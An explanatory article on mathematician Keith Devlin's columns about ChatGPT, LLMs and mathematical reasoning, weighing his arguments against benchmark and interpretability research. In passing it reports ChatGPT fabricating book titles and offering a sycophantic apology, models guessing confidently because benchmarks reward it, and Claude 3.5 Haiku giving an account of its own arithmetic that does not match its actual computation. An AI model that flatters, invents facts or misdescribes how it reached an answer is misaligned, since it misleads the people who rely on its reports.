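# Keith Devlin on ChatGPT, large language models and mathematical reasoning

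## Who is Keith Devlin, and why did he doubt machine understanding before ChatGPT?

Keith Devlin (born 1947) is a British-American mathematician, emeritus at Stanford University, who has spent much of his career explaining mathematics to non-mathematicians. He began as a set theorist, moved into the study of language and information, and appeared for years on National Public Radio as "the Math Guy". Since January 1996 he has written a monthly column, "Devlin's Angle", for the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), a professional society focused mainly on undergraduate teaching.

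Between March 2023 and March 2024, Devlin wrote five of those columns about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind it. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. He held that LLMs handle text without understanding it, that they cannot replace mathematicians, and that their value is in complementing people. He had formed most of that view long before ChatGPT, more from his work on language than from his work in mathematics.

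### From set theory to information

Devlin went to the University of Bristol in 1968 to write a doctorate on the theory of computation, a young field that included artificial intelligence (AI). He soon switched to axiomatic set theory, where Paul Cohen had found a method in 1963 for showing that the standard axioms cannot settle certain statements. Computation looked primitive by comparison, Devlin recounts in *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?* (2024). He finished his doctorate in 1971 and stayed with set theory for more than a decade.

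The Apple Macintosh brought Devlin back to computers in 1984. Programming had always felt like algebra to him, writing instructions that act on numbers. On a Mac, the user opened, moved and closed things, and Devlin recalls in *How can we picture information?* (2022) that he asked what those things were. "Information" was the obvious answer, but he could not say what information was.

Devlin went to Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) in 1987 to pursue that question. He expected to stay a year but settled in the United States, and he returned to CSLI as executive director in 2001. The researchers there spent many seminar hours on how a sentence as plain as "It's raining" puts a listener into a state of mind that matches the speaker's. They wanted a theory that covered communication with machines as well as between people. With Duska Rosenberg, a British sociolinguist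 and ethnographer, Devlin applied the results to communication in workplaces. After September 2001 he used the same techniques in intelligence analysis for the US Department of Defense, as he describes in the second part of *How Can We Picture Information?* (2022). He also co-founded H-STAR, a Stanford institute for research on people and technology. He regards the work that began with Rosenberg as his best mathematical work by far, though none of it appeared in a mathematics journal.

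### Dreyfus and the problem of context

Devlin traces his coolness towards AI to a book he read early in his career, *What Computers Can't Do*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Many AI researchers dismissed Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT had already answered Dreyfus's earlier writing with a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". But Dreyfus's criticisms seemed right to Devlin, and in 2024 he wrote that they still did.

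The central argument of Dreyfus (1972) is that a computer faces an endless regress because it gets isolated facts and applies rules to them. Which facts matter, and what they mean, depends on the situation. The computer can recognise the situation only by applying more rules, which themselves hold only in some wider situation. In his account, people avoid the regress because they are always already in a situation that their bodies, needs and upbringing have made meaningful to them.

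His example is a remark about a knife, which a listener can understand only by knowing whether the setting is a home, an operating theatre or a fight. A programmer can write rules for telling these settings apart, but the rules will rely on features of the scene that are themselves ambiguous without a broader setting. Dreyfus later refined the point in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer* (1998), arguing that for people the ambiguity "simply does not arise" because they never meet the words outside a context.

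It is less clear how far this argument applies to LLMs than Devlin's loyalty to the book suggests. Dreyfus was attacking programs whose developers tried to write down the rules and facts of everyday life. Nobody writes such rules for an LLM, which gets whatever knowledge it has from training. Dreyfus did ask whether a computer might start out like a child and become intelligent by learning. He doubted it, but said that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of his day.

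In the book, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He classed theorem-proving as formal, meaning that computers could do it in principle, even where the search was too large in practice. He put understanding natural language in the last area, the "nonformal", and wrote "None" in his table's row for suitable kinds of program. But LLMs wrote fluent prose well before they were any good at proofs, which counts against Dreyfus as a guide to what computers will *do*. Devlin relies more on the other half of Dreyfus's argument, that human thought grows out of living in the world, which fluent output does not refute.

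Devlin tried AI research in the mid-1980s, when he joined a team at the British technology company Logica. The project was funded by the Alvey Programme, the UK government's response to Japan's plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. He did not stay long, because Dreyfus's critique seemed to him as pertinent as ever. But he was excited by David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland's work on "parallel distributed processing", because they were trying to model how the brain works. Their neural networks are forerunners of today's LLMs. He also came away thinking that AI might do well in language processing and in mediating between people, provided the aim was to complement human intelligence and not to replace it. This idea of complementarity runs through all his later columns.

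Devlin's Stanford colleagues strengthened his doubts. Besides Rosenberg, they included the psycholinguist Herb Clark, who studied how people build up common ground in conversation, and Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer who had turned against the older approach. Devlin connects Winograd's change of mind with early work on physical robots, whose programs kept failing in the real world. But the program that made Winograd famous moved toy blocks in a simulated world, and according to Dreyfus, Winograd lost faith because such miniature worlds failed to extend to ordinary life.

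Clifford Nass, another Stanford colleague, gave Devlin a different reason for caution. Nass had studied how readily a few simple cues lead people to treat a device as an intelligent agent. In *Leveraging Human Intelligence* (2015), Devlin describes a visit to a Japanese laboratory where a robot had a camera for a face, two painted white balls for eyes and paperclips for eyebrows. A very simple program turned the eyes towards whoever moved and raised the eyebrows at whoever spoke. Devlin knew how the trick worked but still felt throughout the visit that the robot was following what he said. He concluded that he had never encountered a machine that deserved to be called "thinking", and saw no evidence that one was possible.

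In the same 2015 essay, he granted that machines often make decisions "much more effectively and reliably than people can". But he treated performance and thought as separate, so a machine could outdo people at a task without changing his mind about whether it was thinking. That makes this part of his position hard to test by measuring how well machines perform.

### Two ways to process language

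The first of the five columns, *Might May Not Always Make Right; but it Often Wins* (2023), is mostly a memoir, and Devlin says little in it about ChatGPT. He contrasts two research programmes. When he arrived at CSLI, people working on natural language processing were trying to give theories of syntax (the form of strings of symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean) enough mathematical structure for engineers to turn them into programs. The useful results included early work behind the speech systems in cars.

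The World Wide Web then supplied more text than anyone had had before. Devlin describes how two of Winograd's students applied a new search algorithm to the Web and went on to found Google. Their success, he writes, opened up another approach to language processing, which was to skip the theory and match patterns across huge collections of human writing. Such a system would be right for most people most of the time, and more data would keep reducing its errors. Devlin does not dispute that this approach won, but he objects that a statistical system works only on the signal, the words themselves. Intelligence analysts also need to know the circumstances in which someone produced those words and in which someone else will use them.

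Devlin and Rosenberg (2006), in *Information in the Study of Human Interaction*, illustrate this with two sentences from a child's story that the sociologist Harvey Sacks had made famous: "The baby cried. The mommy picked it up." Almost every English speaker understands that the woman is this baby's mother and that she picked up the baby because it was crying. Yet there is no "its" before "mommy", "it" could be a toy, and nothing in the second sentence means "because". Listeners infer all of this from what they know about babies and mothers.

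Situation theory, which the mathematician Jon Barwise and the philosopher John Perry began at Stanford, is an attempt to put that background into the mathematics. Its basic items of information, which Devlin named "infons", have the form ⟨⟨R, a₁, …, aₙ, 1⟩⟩, meaning that the objects a₁ to aₙ stand in the relation R. A 0 in place of the 1 means that they do not. Whether an infon is true depends on the situation, a limited part of the world, and s ⊨ σ means that the infon σ holds in the situation s. Regularities called constraints link one type of situation to another, such as smoke to fire, so someone familiar with that constraint can learn about a fire by seeing only the smoke. In the story, the listener relies in the same way on familiarity with how families behave.

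Devlin's main example in the column is the Liar Paradox, which Barwise and John Etchemendy resolved with these tools. Suppose someone asserts "This claim is not true", and call the claim p. In their treatment, p has to be about some situation s, which makes its context explicit, so p amounts to s ⊨ ⟨⟨true, p, 0⟩⟩. If p were true, then s would contain the fact that p is not true, which is a contradiction. So p is not true. Normally this would bring the paradox back, because p is the claim that p is not true. Here there is no contradiction, because p is only about s, and the argument shows only that the fact of p's untruth lies outside s.

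It is an elegant result, but it does not show that a language system needs such a theory to work, and Devlin does not claim that it does. His later summary of the column, in the index *Devlin's Angle Posts*, is blunter. He writes that ChatGPT shows fluent language processing is possible "if you ignore understanding", and that history will tell whether that is a step forward or a distraction.

### How an LLM produces text

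Devlin wrote in *ChatGPT: for Mathematicians, a Tool in Search of Good Applications* (2023) that people who had followed AI for years expected LLMs to fail because the programs were in essence "just word autocomplete on steroids". That description of the mechanism is roughly accurate.

The program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the formula calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The parameters start out random, so at first these probabilities are useless. In training, a computer runs the formula over real text, compares the probabilities with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. It repeats this over enormous amounts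 of text.

The program writes by using the finished formula in a loop. After "The baby cried. The mommy picked", the formula might give "it" a probability of 0.5 and "him" 0.2 (invented numbers), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. The same question can therefore get different answers. Developers usually train the model further, on worked examples and by rewarding good answers, which changes the probabilities but not the loop.

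Engineers call the text so far the model's "context", but this is not context in Devlin's sense, because the formula gets no part of the situation beyond what is in its input. But the regularities that Sacks's listeners depend on are partly reflected in millions of other sentences about babies and mothers, and training picks up those patterns. Devlin and Rosenberg explicitly allow the agent that picks up information to be a "human, animal, or machine", so situation theory does not rule out a machine. It is still disputed whether a system trained only on the word "smoke" appearing near the word "fire" has learned anything about smoke.

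Mathematics is a special case because form alone can determine whether a proof is correct. Devlin explains in *Modeling Real Reasoning* (2009) that a proof in formal logic is a finite sequence of statements σ₁, …, σₙ, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way because it is far too cumbersome. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or a program supplies the statement and the proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules. It doesn't need to understand what the symbols mean, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind.

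### The five columns

The months below follow Devlin's column archive. His index, which runs to December 2025, lists no later column about LLMs.

- **March 2023:** *Might May Not Always Make Right; but it Often Wins*, on the two approaches to language processing.
- **May 2023:** *Does AI Pose a Threat to Mathematics Education?*, on LLMs alone and in combination with mathematical software.
- **June 2023:** *When Patterns Mislead*, on ChatGPT's success in a British school-leaving examination with the help of Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers to mathematical questions.
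- **July 2023:** *ChatGPT: for Mathematicians, a Tool in Search of Good Applications*, on the chatbot's failures with mathematical requests.
- **March 2024:** *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, on what LLMs can and cannot contribute to new mathematics.

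## What did Devlin say ChatGPT could and could not do in 2023?

Devlin's columns of May, June and July 2023 all rest on the claim that ChatGPT predicts text and has, as he put it in July, "no notion of truth or accuracy built in". Its output will be fluent, and much of it will be correct because most of what people have written is correct. But the program works on syntax, so users can never be sure that a given answer is right and have to check it against reality themselves.

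Devlin argues that nothing in ChatGPT's process guarantees a right answer, not that its answers are usually wrong. Syntax alone does not explain this, because proof assistants such as Lean also work on syntax. But Lean's rules lead only from truths to truths, while ChatGPT picks a probable next word, which may not continue the argument validly. As one remedy, the mathematician Emily Riehl said on Science Friday that mathematicians should throw away any AI-written prose proof that people cannot follow and ask for a formalized one.

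### Does an LLM search its corpus?

An LLM computes each token from its learned parameters and does not consult a database when it writes. Devlin gets this wrong. In June, Devlin (2023), in *When Patterns Mislead*, described LLMs as working on "just (character) frequency in the textual database", and in July he wrote that the prediction is based on "a search of a large corpus of text". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Devlin cites with approval, had this right in an interview that KOAA quotes, where he marvelled that so much language can be "collapsed down to this set of parameters".

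Devlin asked ChatGPT for books and papers he had written on certain topics. A search would have returned existing titles, but ChatGPT made titles up, often using words from his real titles or those of his collaborators.

His warning about reliability still holds after the correction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain plausible falsehoods without assuming any search. If a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, they argue, ordinary statistical pressures in training will produce errors. The usual tests then make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing, so guessing always beats leaving a blank. If a wrong answer lost c points, the average would be p − c(1 − p), and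 guessing would beat a blank only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks so that they stop penalising uncertainty. Human raters add to the problem, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

"No notion of truth" fairly describes basic training, which rewards a model for matching human text whether or not the text is true. But the phrase needs more qualification, because *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In a well-calibrated model, answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. So the parameters contain some imperfect information about whether an answer is likely to be correct.

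The correction most weakens Devlin's claim that ChatGPT understands nothing. That claim would hardly need defending if ChatGPT only looked up character frequencies, but it is much less obvious for a system with billions of learned parameters, so Devlin needs a separate argument for it.

### Counterfeit money

In May, Devlin (2023) pointed out in *Does AI Pose a Threat to Mathematics Education?* that a red car is a kind of car, but counterfeit money is not a kind of money. It looks like money but lacks the right connection to a society and its financial system. He argued that "artificial intelligence" and "machine understanding" are phrases like "counterfeit money". Confusing machine understanding with human understanding is "a fundamental category error", the mistake of treating something as a member of a class it does not belong to. He would have preferred engineers to find new words, as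 people did for the bicycle instead of calling it an artificial horse.

The comparison with counterfeit money explains why better output does not impress Devlin. A note is counterfeit because of where it came from, however convincing it is. He says human language is social "all the way down", and he tells anyone who thinks an LLM comes close to it to take a course in sociolinguistics.

This argument has two problems. Devlin concedes in the same column that people cannot explain well what they mean by understanding, though he insists that they know. It is hard to prove that machines fall outside a class whose boundaries nobody can state. The analogy also fits mathematics badly, because a correct proof is still correct whatever produced it, whereas a forged note loses its value once the bank spots it. Devlin might well accept this second point, since he says that AI systems are useful and expects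 ChatGPT to join the mathematician's toolkit.

The category argument is also hard to reconcile with his examples of ChatGPT's mistakes. If machines are the sort of thing that cannot understand, a wrong answer is no more evidence about understanding than a right one.

### What the trials found

The examples are all informal. Devlin's daughter, a former Google employee, ran a simple test and found that ChatGPT lacked basic number sense and contradicted itself. Other mathematicians noticed similar lapses, including Ken Ono, who recalled in Physics Today that earlier versions treated 9.11 as larger than 9.8. In his July column, Devlin captioned an exchange from the social network Mastodon "Full marks for persistence, none for accuracy." In the exchange, which had appeared on 23 June, ChatGPT failed on a simple question about prime numbers and kept producing nonsense.

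Devlin's own main trial of ChatGPT was in set theory, his old field. He asked it for the ten most influential set theorists of the past 70 years. He agreed with six of the names. The other four had done their work before that period, though he allowed that it was still influential. Robert Solovay, who in Devlin's view dominated the field for many years, was missing. When Devlin asked why, ChatGPT gave "a groveling apology" and a list of Solovay's results that left out or garbled the most important ones. The response reminded him of a student who had skipped the reading and done a last-minute Google search. The apology is less surprising, because developers train chatbots on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

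Devlin also asked ChatGPT for a list of comparable titles from the past ten years, which he needed for a book proposal. The list was almost perfect. He removed one book, added another, and checked on Amazon that the rest existed.

One wrong answer shows that ChatGPT could fail at something easy, which is enough to support Devlin's claim about certainty. But a few unrepeated trials cannot show how often it failed or whether the next version would fail too.

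In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes and composites fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 got about half the numbers right because it called almost all of them composite. Someone who tested it on only one number would probably have concluded that it knew nothing about primes if the number was prime, and would have found nothing wrong if it was composite.

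Chen and colleagues suggest that the change came from how the models responded to an instruction to think step by step. When asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 worked out the square root, listed the primes below it, checked whether any of them divided the number, and correctly concluded that it is prime. The June version skipped the steps and answered "No".

Better evidence than Devlin's examples was available in 2023. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, assembled 709 prompts and had experts rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 3.5 as the pass mark. The 9 January version of ChatGPT averaged 3.20. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts, failing only on olympiad problems and one set of graduate-level exercises. Even the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2023), who called his trial a "little experiment", thought up twenty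 questions and published them with the unedited answers.

One answer in the collection illustrates what Devlin meant by fluent nonsense. The task was to prove that if two sets A and B are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point from A and a point from B. ChatGPT replied that the statement was false and gave a horizontal and a vertical line segment, whose sum is a solid square, as a counterexample. It worked out the sum correctly, but the counterexample fails because the square is compact: a set in the plane is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. Frieder and colleagues found that the models almost never expressed uncertainty, even when they were completely wrong.

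This supports Devlin's description of the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. The jump to GPT-4 also shows how quickly such a description could go out of date.

### Homework and examinations

The June column is mostly about a result from Conrad Wolfram, a co-founder of the European arm of the company that makes Wolfram Alpha. In *Game Over for Maths A-level*, he reported that ChatGPT scored 43% on a paper from the British mathematics A-level, the exam that pupils take at 18 and universities use for admission. With a plug-in connecting it to Wolfram Alpha, it scored 96%.

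The result comes from one paper, and Wolfram had a product in the test and had long campaigned for a computer-based curriculum. Still, 53 points is a large gap, and it makes sense because the LLM handles the wording of the question and the mathematical software does the calculation. Devlin expected many more such pairings, with LLMs as the "user-friendly front-ends" to specialised programs.

Wolfram concluded that schools should change what they teach rather than ban AI, and Devlin agreed. He argued that mathematics examinations had always been a proxy, because they test whether someone can solve tightly constrained problems with a single precise answer, which rarely come up when people use mathematics in the world. The proxy had worked well enough for enough students in earlier times, but he thought it should have been dropped in the late 1980s, when programs such as Mathematica arrived,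 and that the A-level result meant reform could wait no longer.

In a July column, Devlin called the fear that students would cheat on homework by giving their questions to ChatGPT "simply not justified". He argued that novices cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so copying will not earn them top marks. He also argued that students who know enough to use it well have already shown proficiency, if the test measures thinking ability. But he added at the end of the column that "standard tests are toast" when ChatGPT has the Wolfram Alpha plug-in.

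This was his weakest argument, even in 2023. A student who copies answers needs a decent average mark, not certainty that each answer is right. GPT-4 already gave perfect answers to 70% of the competition problems that Frieder and colleagues gave it from one standard collection. The exception for Wolfram Alpha also applies to homework as much as to tests. Months later, in November 2023, Chris Sangwin gave the talk behind the IMA's *Why I Am not (too) Worried about AI and Education*. He was also fairly calm about AI, but assumed it would soon do the problems he set to the standard of a first-class student.

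By June 2026, Jackson (2026) was joking in *The Great AI Panic of 2026* about the work ChatGPT had written for his mathematics students in Maine, and newspaper readers were calling for a return to supervised, handwritten exams.

Devlin's advice about who should use an LLM has held up better. He thought it was "a useful tool" for someone who knows the field and wants a first draft of a list or historical summary to check. He considered it "a recipe for disaster" for a novice, and recommended asking a human expert or doing a keyword search instead. Frieder and colleagues similarly recommended ChatGPT as an assistant for users proficient enough to judge whether its output was correct.

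### Performance, competence and the illusion of intelligence

Devlin holds that ChatGPT understands nothing, and that many people felt it did because they supplied the intelligence themselves. People are so practised at conversation that they assume whatever talks back has a mind, and they repair its mistakes without noticing, as they do with each other. He cites *The Media Equation*, a book his colleague Clifford Nass wrote with Byron Reeves about how people treat computers and televisions like other people. His earliest example is Eliza, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote between 1964 and 1966 that used a handful of rules to turn a user's remarks back into questions. Devlin calls LLMs "vastly scaled-up" versions of Eliza, though he grants that their architecture is very different.

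He also compares ChatGPT with *The Bible Code*, a bestseller about hidden messages in the Bible. People look for patterns so eagerly that they find them in random data and then come up with a theory to explain them. But the comparison goes too far, because readers imagined the messages, whereas a mark of 96% depends on whether the answers match the mark scheme. The illusion explains why people see a mind behind the answers, but not why the answers are right.

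Devlin draws on Rodney Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. When a person does one thing well (a performance), observers infer a wider ability (competence), and they are usually right. Brooks (2017) gives the example of someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park. That person will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer such questions. In the 2023 interview that Devlin recommends, as quoted by Futurism, Brooks warned against making the same inference about LLMs.

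The Frisbee questions are no longer much of a test, since a chatbot can answer them, but the warning still applied to the models of 2023. In the prime-number experiment, GPT-4 had the right method for testing 4323 for divisibility but made a division error that few people who could explain the method would make. It stated that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder, when the answer is exactly 1441.

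If success at one task is weak evidence about a machine's other abilities, then so is failure, and a chatbot that makes mistakes with simple numbers may still be good at something harder. Devlin also goes further than Brooks, who thinks that human-like machine intelligence is possible in principle, though very far off. Devlin writes that there is "no possibility" of AI, at least as presently conceived, becoming smarter than people, and that computers have no intelligence at all and are "just very good at faking it". Brooks's warning against hasty inference cannot establish these stronger claims.

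Devlin applies the same distinction to students. He thinks schools have long mistaken exam performance for competence. The distinction is also a reason to doubt his confidence about homework. *Performance and Competence*, a post on the academic blog Inframethodology, starts from the same interview with Brooks and concludes that teachers can no longer judge what students know from work they do at home.

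### The danger Devlin saw

Devlin thought the researchers warning about AI in 2023 had a point, but he did not expect machines of superior intelligence. He feared that societies would be "seduced by an appearance of intelligence" into letting AI systems act alone on tasks that need real intelligence. He believed this was already happening in the legal system.

The risk is real, but it doesn't rule out the other one. Devlin himself says that computers far outperform people, and a chess program wins whether or not it understands chess. A system that outperforms people at something harmful would be dangerous even if he is right that it has no intelligence.

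Devlin's tone was darker by March 2024. He endorsed the warnings of the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors that LLMs could harm society, and thought that strict controls might follow. He wrote that there is no going back from such developments and that "this may be an Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He did not explain the comparison, but the passage is about social harm and irreversible change and does not mention machines outwitting people. He suggested that one of the few real benefits might be to mathematics, science and engineering, "where truth and the real world are unshakable metrics".

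## Why did Devlin think LLMs would assist mathematicians and not replace them?

Devlin gave his fullest answer in March 2024, in *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?* He asked whether there are mathematical problems that people can solve and AI cannot, and answered, "I will argue that there are." He wrote that long-standing problems like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, "may be examples". (AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026.) He added that nobody can prove his claim that AI cannot solve some problems, because it is a universal negative, and offered prima facie evidence instead. He also guessed that LLMs would soon help people work on the hypothesis. He was less careful in the heading over his argument, "Why LLMs (and AI in general) will not replace human mathematicians",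 which includes all AI although almost everything under it is about LLMs.

### The tower argument

Devlin does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Mathematical concepts are abstractions from the physical and social world. Advanced concepts are abstractions from earlier ones, so a "tower" of abstractions connects each of them to the world.
2. Mathematicians climb these towers as students. Their concepts are therefore grounded, meaning linked to experience of the world, even if they are not aware of it.
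3. People make mathematical discoveries by seeing patterns in what the symbols mean.
4. An LLM has only the text at the top of the towers, and it finds patterns only in the symbols.
5. So some aspects of mathematical discovery are beyond an LLM.

His main example of a tower is number. Some 10,000 years ago, Sumerian traders kept accounts with physical tokens. For most of history after that, a number was always a number *of* something, such as seven camels, and number words worked as adjectives. In *Algebra. It's powerful. But it's not what it was* (2024), Devlin quotes an equation from an eleventh-century Arabic textbook: "eighty-one shays equal eight māls and one hundred ninety-six dirhams". A shay is the unknown, a māl is its square, and a dirham is a unit, named after a silver coin. In modern notation this is 81x = 8x² + 196, which has x = 4 as one solution. But the medieval equation contains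 no multiplication. It describes two bags of coins with the same value. If a shay is worth 4 and a māl 16, each bag is worth 324.

Negative numbers make no sense on this view, because no bag holds minus three coins. Most seventeenth-century mathematicians refused to recognise them, though they used them in the middle of calculations. Around 1670 Newton tried defining a number as the ratio of one length to another, which made it an object in its own right. Mathematicians completed this change only in the early twentieth century, when they defined numbers by axioms. Groups, rings and Hilbert spaces are more abstract still.

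Devlin thinks children learn the most basic part of mathematics for themselves. In *Where do our numbers come from?* (2025), he describes them chanting number words while touching objects or raising fingers, until they realise that the last word is the answer to "How many?" This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because an LLM is trained on a great deal of text about counting but has none of this physical experience.

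However, the same 2025 column raises a problem for step 3. Devlin explains there that modern mathematics works like a game. The rules define numbers, as they define chess pieces, so it does not matter what numbers are made of. He adds that the game is useful in the world only because mathematicians wrote its rules after analysing centuries of practice. That history explains why the rules are good, but someone who inherits them can play without knowing it.

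A month before the AI column, in *How did human beings acquire the ability to do mathematics?* (2024), Devlin described mathematics as a kind of "offline thinking". The brain manipulates mental tokens in place of things, without sensory input or any resulting action. This makes a mathematician at work sound more like a program than the picture of towers does. But the mathematician's tokens come from a different source than the program's, which is the point of his comparison with counterfeit money.

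### Cars, bicycles and dating apps

In July 2023, Devlin wrote that chatbots provide "IA", or intelligence augmentation, rather than AI, because the intelligence belongs to the user. He did not include autonomous systems, which he called "a whole separate topic". Two months earlier, he had compared AI systems with his car and his bicycle, which do some things better than legs can but bring new risks. "Neither is better than the other," he wrote, and the benefit comes from using them "in a symbiotic way".

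Devlin thought LLMs could serve as front ends to mathematical software. He expected them to help more with Mathematica, which takes time to learn, than with Wolfram Alpha, which is already easy to use. He also thought LLMs could point mathematicians to papers and people they had not heard of, like "dating apps for mathematicians trying to prove theorems". Such introductions already happen by luck, when two researchers meet and find that each knows something the other needs.

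Devlin's most ambitious suggestion was that an LLM might detect patterns in the whole mathematical literature that no one could read widely enough to notice. Many of these patterns would mean nothing, but some might matter. He did not rule out that this would one day lead to a new theorem, which might be known as "ChatGPT-7's Theorem", but he thought it "perhaps highly unlikely".

This last use does not fit well with the idea that LLMs are only assistants. Seeing that two distant fields share a structure can be the hard part, and a program that finds the shared structure has made part of the discovery. The comparison with vehicles is also weak support for the view that LLMs won't replace mathematicians. Cars did not replace walking, but they did replace horses, despite working nothing like them. So we can't infer whether LLMs will replace mathematicians from the fact that they work differently.

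### Parrots and teapots

Devlin drew on two papers for his account of what LLMs do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender and her co-authors, uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Devlin called the phrase "highly accurate". He added his own comparison, suggesting that an LLM be thought of as a very fancy clock that reports the state of human knowledge on the Internet. A clock has no concept of time, but people build it so that they can read the time from it.

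Most of the column's appendix closely follows the wording of the other paper, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). The three psychologists describe LLMs as "cultural technologies", like writing or libraries, which pass on what people already know. They call this imitation, and contrast it with innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Devlin adopts their premise that nothing in an LLM's training is designed to seek truth, as processes such as perception, causal inference and theory formation do.

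Yiu and colleagues tested the contrast with problems like drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot with a round bottom; and a stove. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time, adults 96%, GPT-4 76% and GPT-3.5 59%. An older OpenAI model chose it 9% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 scored 83% and adults 85%.

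In another task, children played with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks or combinations of blocks on it. Even four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting. The LLMs were given the children's results as text and failed to work out the rule.

These results give Devlin some support, because the models did worst where the familiar association suggested the wrong answer. But GPT-4 scored only nine points below the children, compared with 76 for the older model. The paper's subtitle ends with "(Yet)", and its conclusion is only that machines "may need more" than text and images.

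Devlin also left out a qualification by Yiu and colleagues, who say that reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and adjusts to the result, may come closer to seeking truth, although the two such programs they tested also did poorly with the machine. This matters for mathematics because a program can experiment there without a body, by working out an example or by attempting a proof and finding out whether it is valid. Developers have since made much more use of such feedback in training LLMs.

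More generally, the premise describes the purpose of training, but Devlin uses it to draw conclusions about what a trained model can do. His own theory of how people came to do mathematics shows why that is risky. In his February 2024 column, he argued that accurate spear-throwing, which requires the brain to line up a long chain of muscle commands before the throw, helped prepare the brain for language and mathematics. On this theory, people can do mathematics partly because of an ability that evolved for another purpose.

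### How much do people know about the inside of an LLM?

Devlin wrote that people know how LLMs work "down to the fine detail", but have no real knowledge of how their own minds work. He was right in the sense that engineers design the formula and the training procedure, and can print out every parameter. But they cannot tell from the printout how the model adds two numbers. A year after the column, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the mechanisms behind LLMs' abilities were mostly "unknown".

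Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second, more readable model to approximate Haiku's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another, then tested their conclusions by changing Haiku's activity.

For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas were active between the prompt and the answer, although the prompt does not mention Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

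The researchers also looked at how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features computed a rough sum, near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it gave the school method of carrying the one. That explanation copies how people explain addition, so "parrot" is a fair word for it, but a poor one for the calculation.

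The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year, 1995, can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Devlin had written that the patterns in LLMs reflect "the popularity of the symbols" in their training text, but it is hard to see how popularity alone would produce an adding mechanism that also works in a bibliography.

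In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from three families and found that they encode numbers in almost the same way, as combinations of waves. The waves work roughly like a set of clocks running at different speeds, whose hands together identify the number. The models' encodings of other text, such as words and pieces of words, were not as similar. In most of their tests, the researchers could read a number off a model's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy. They also found that models with more precise waves made fewer arithmetic errors.

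According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that are good at arithmetic treat an operation like a function applied to a number, which goes beyond recalling facts. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports that models' internal activity groups longer solutions by method more than by subject. This evidence is less direct because other LLMs judged which method each group represented.

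None of this shows that the models have grounding in Devlin's sense. A model can encode numbers as waves without any experience of camels or coins, and he could reply that the waves are just more syntax. But step 4 of his argument now looks too simple, because these models contain structures that behave in some ways like numbers. By his own chess analogy, that may be enough for doing mathematics.

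The findings are also patchy. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

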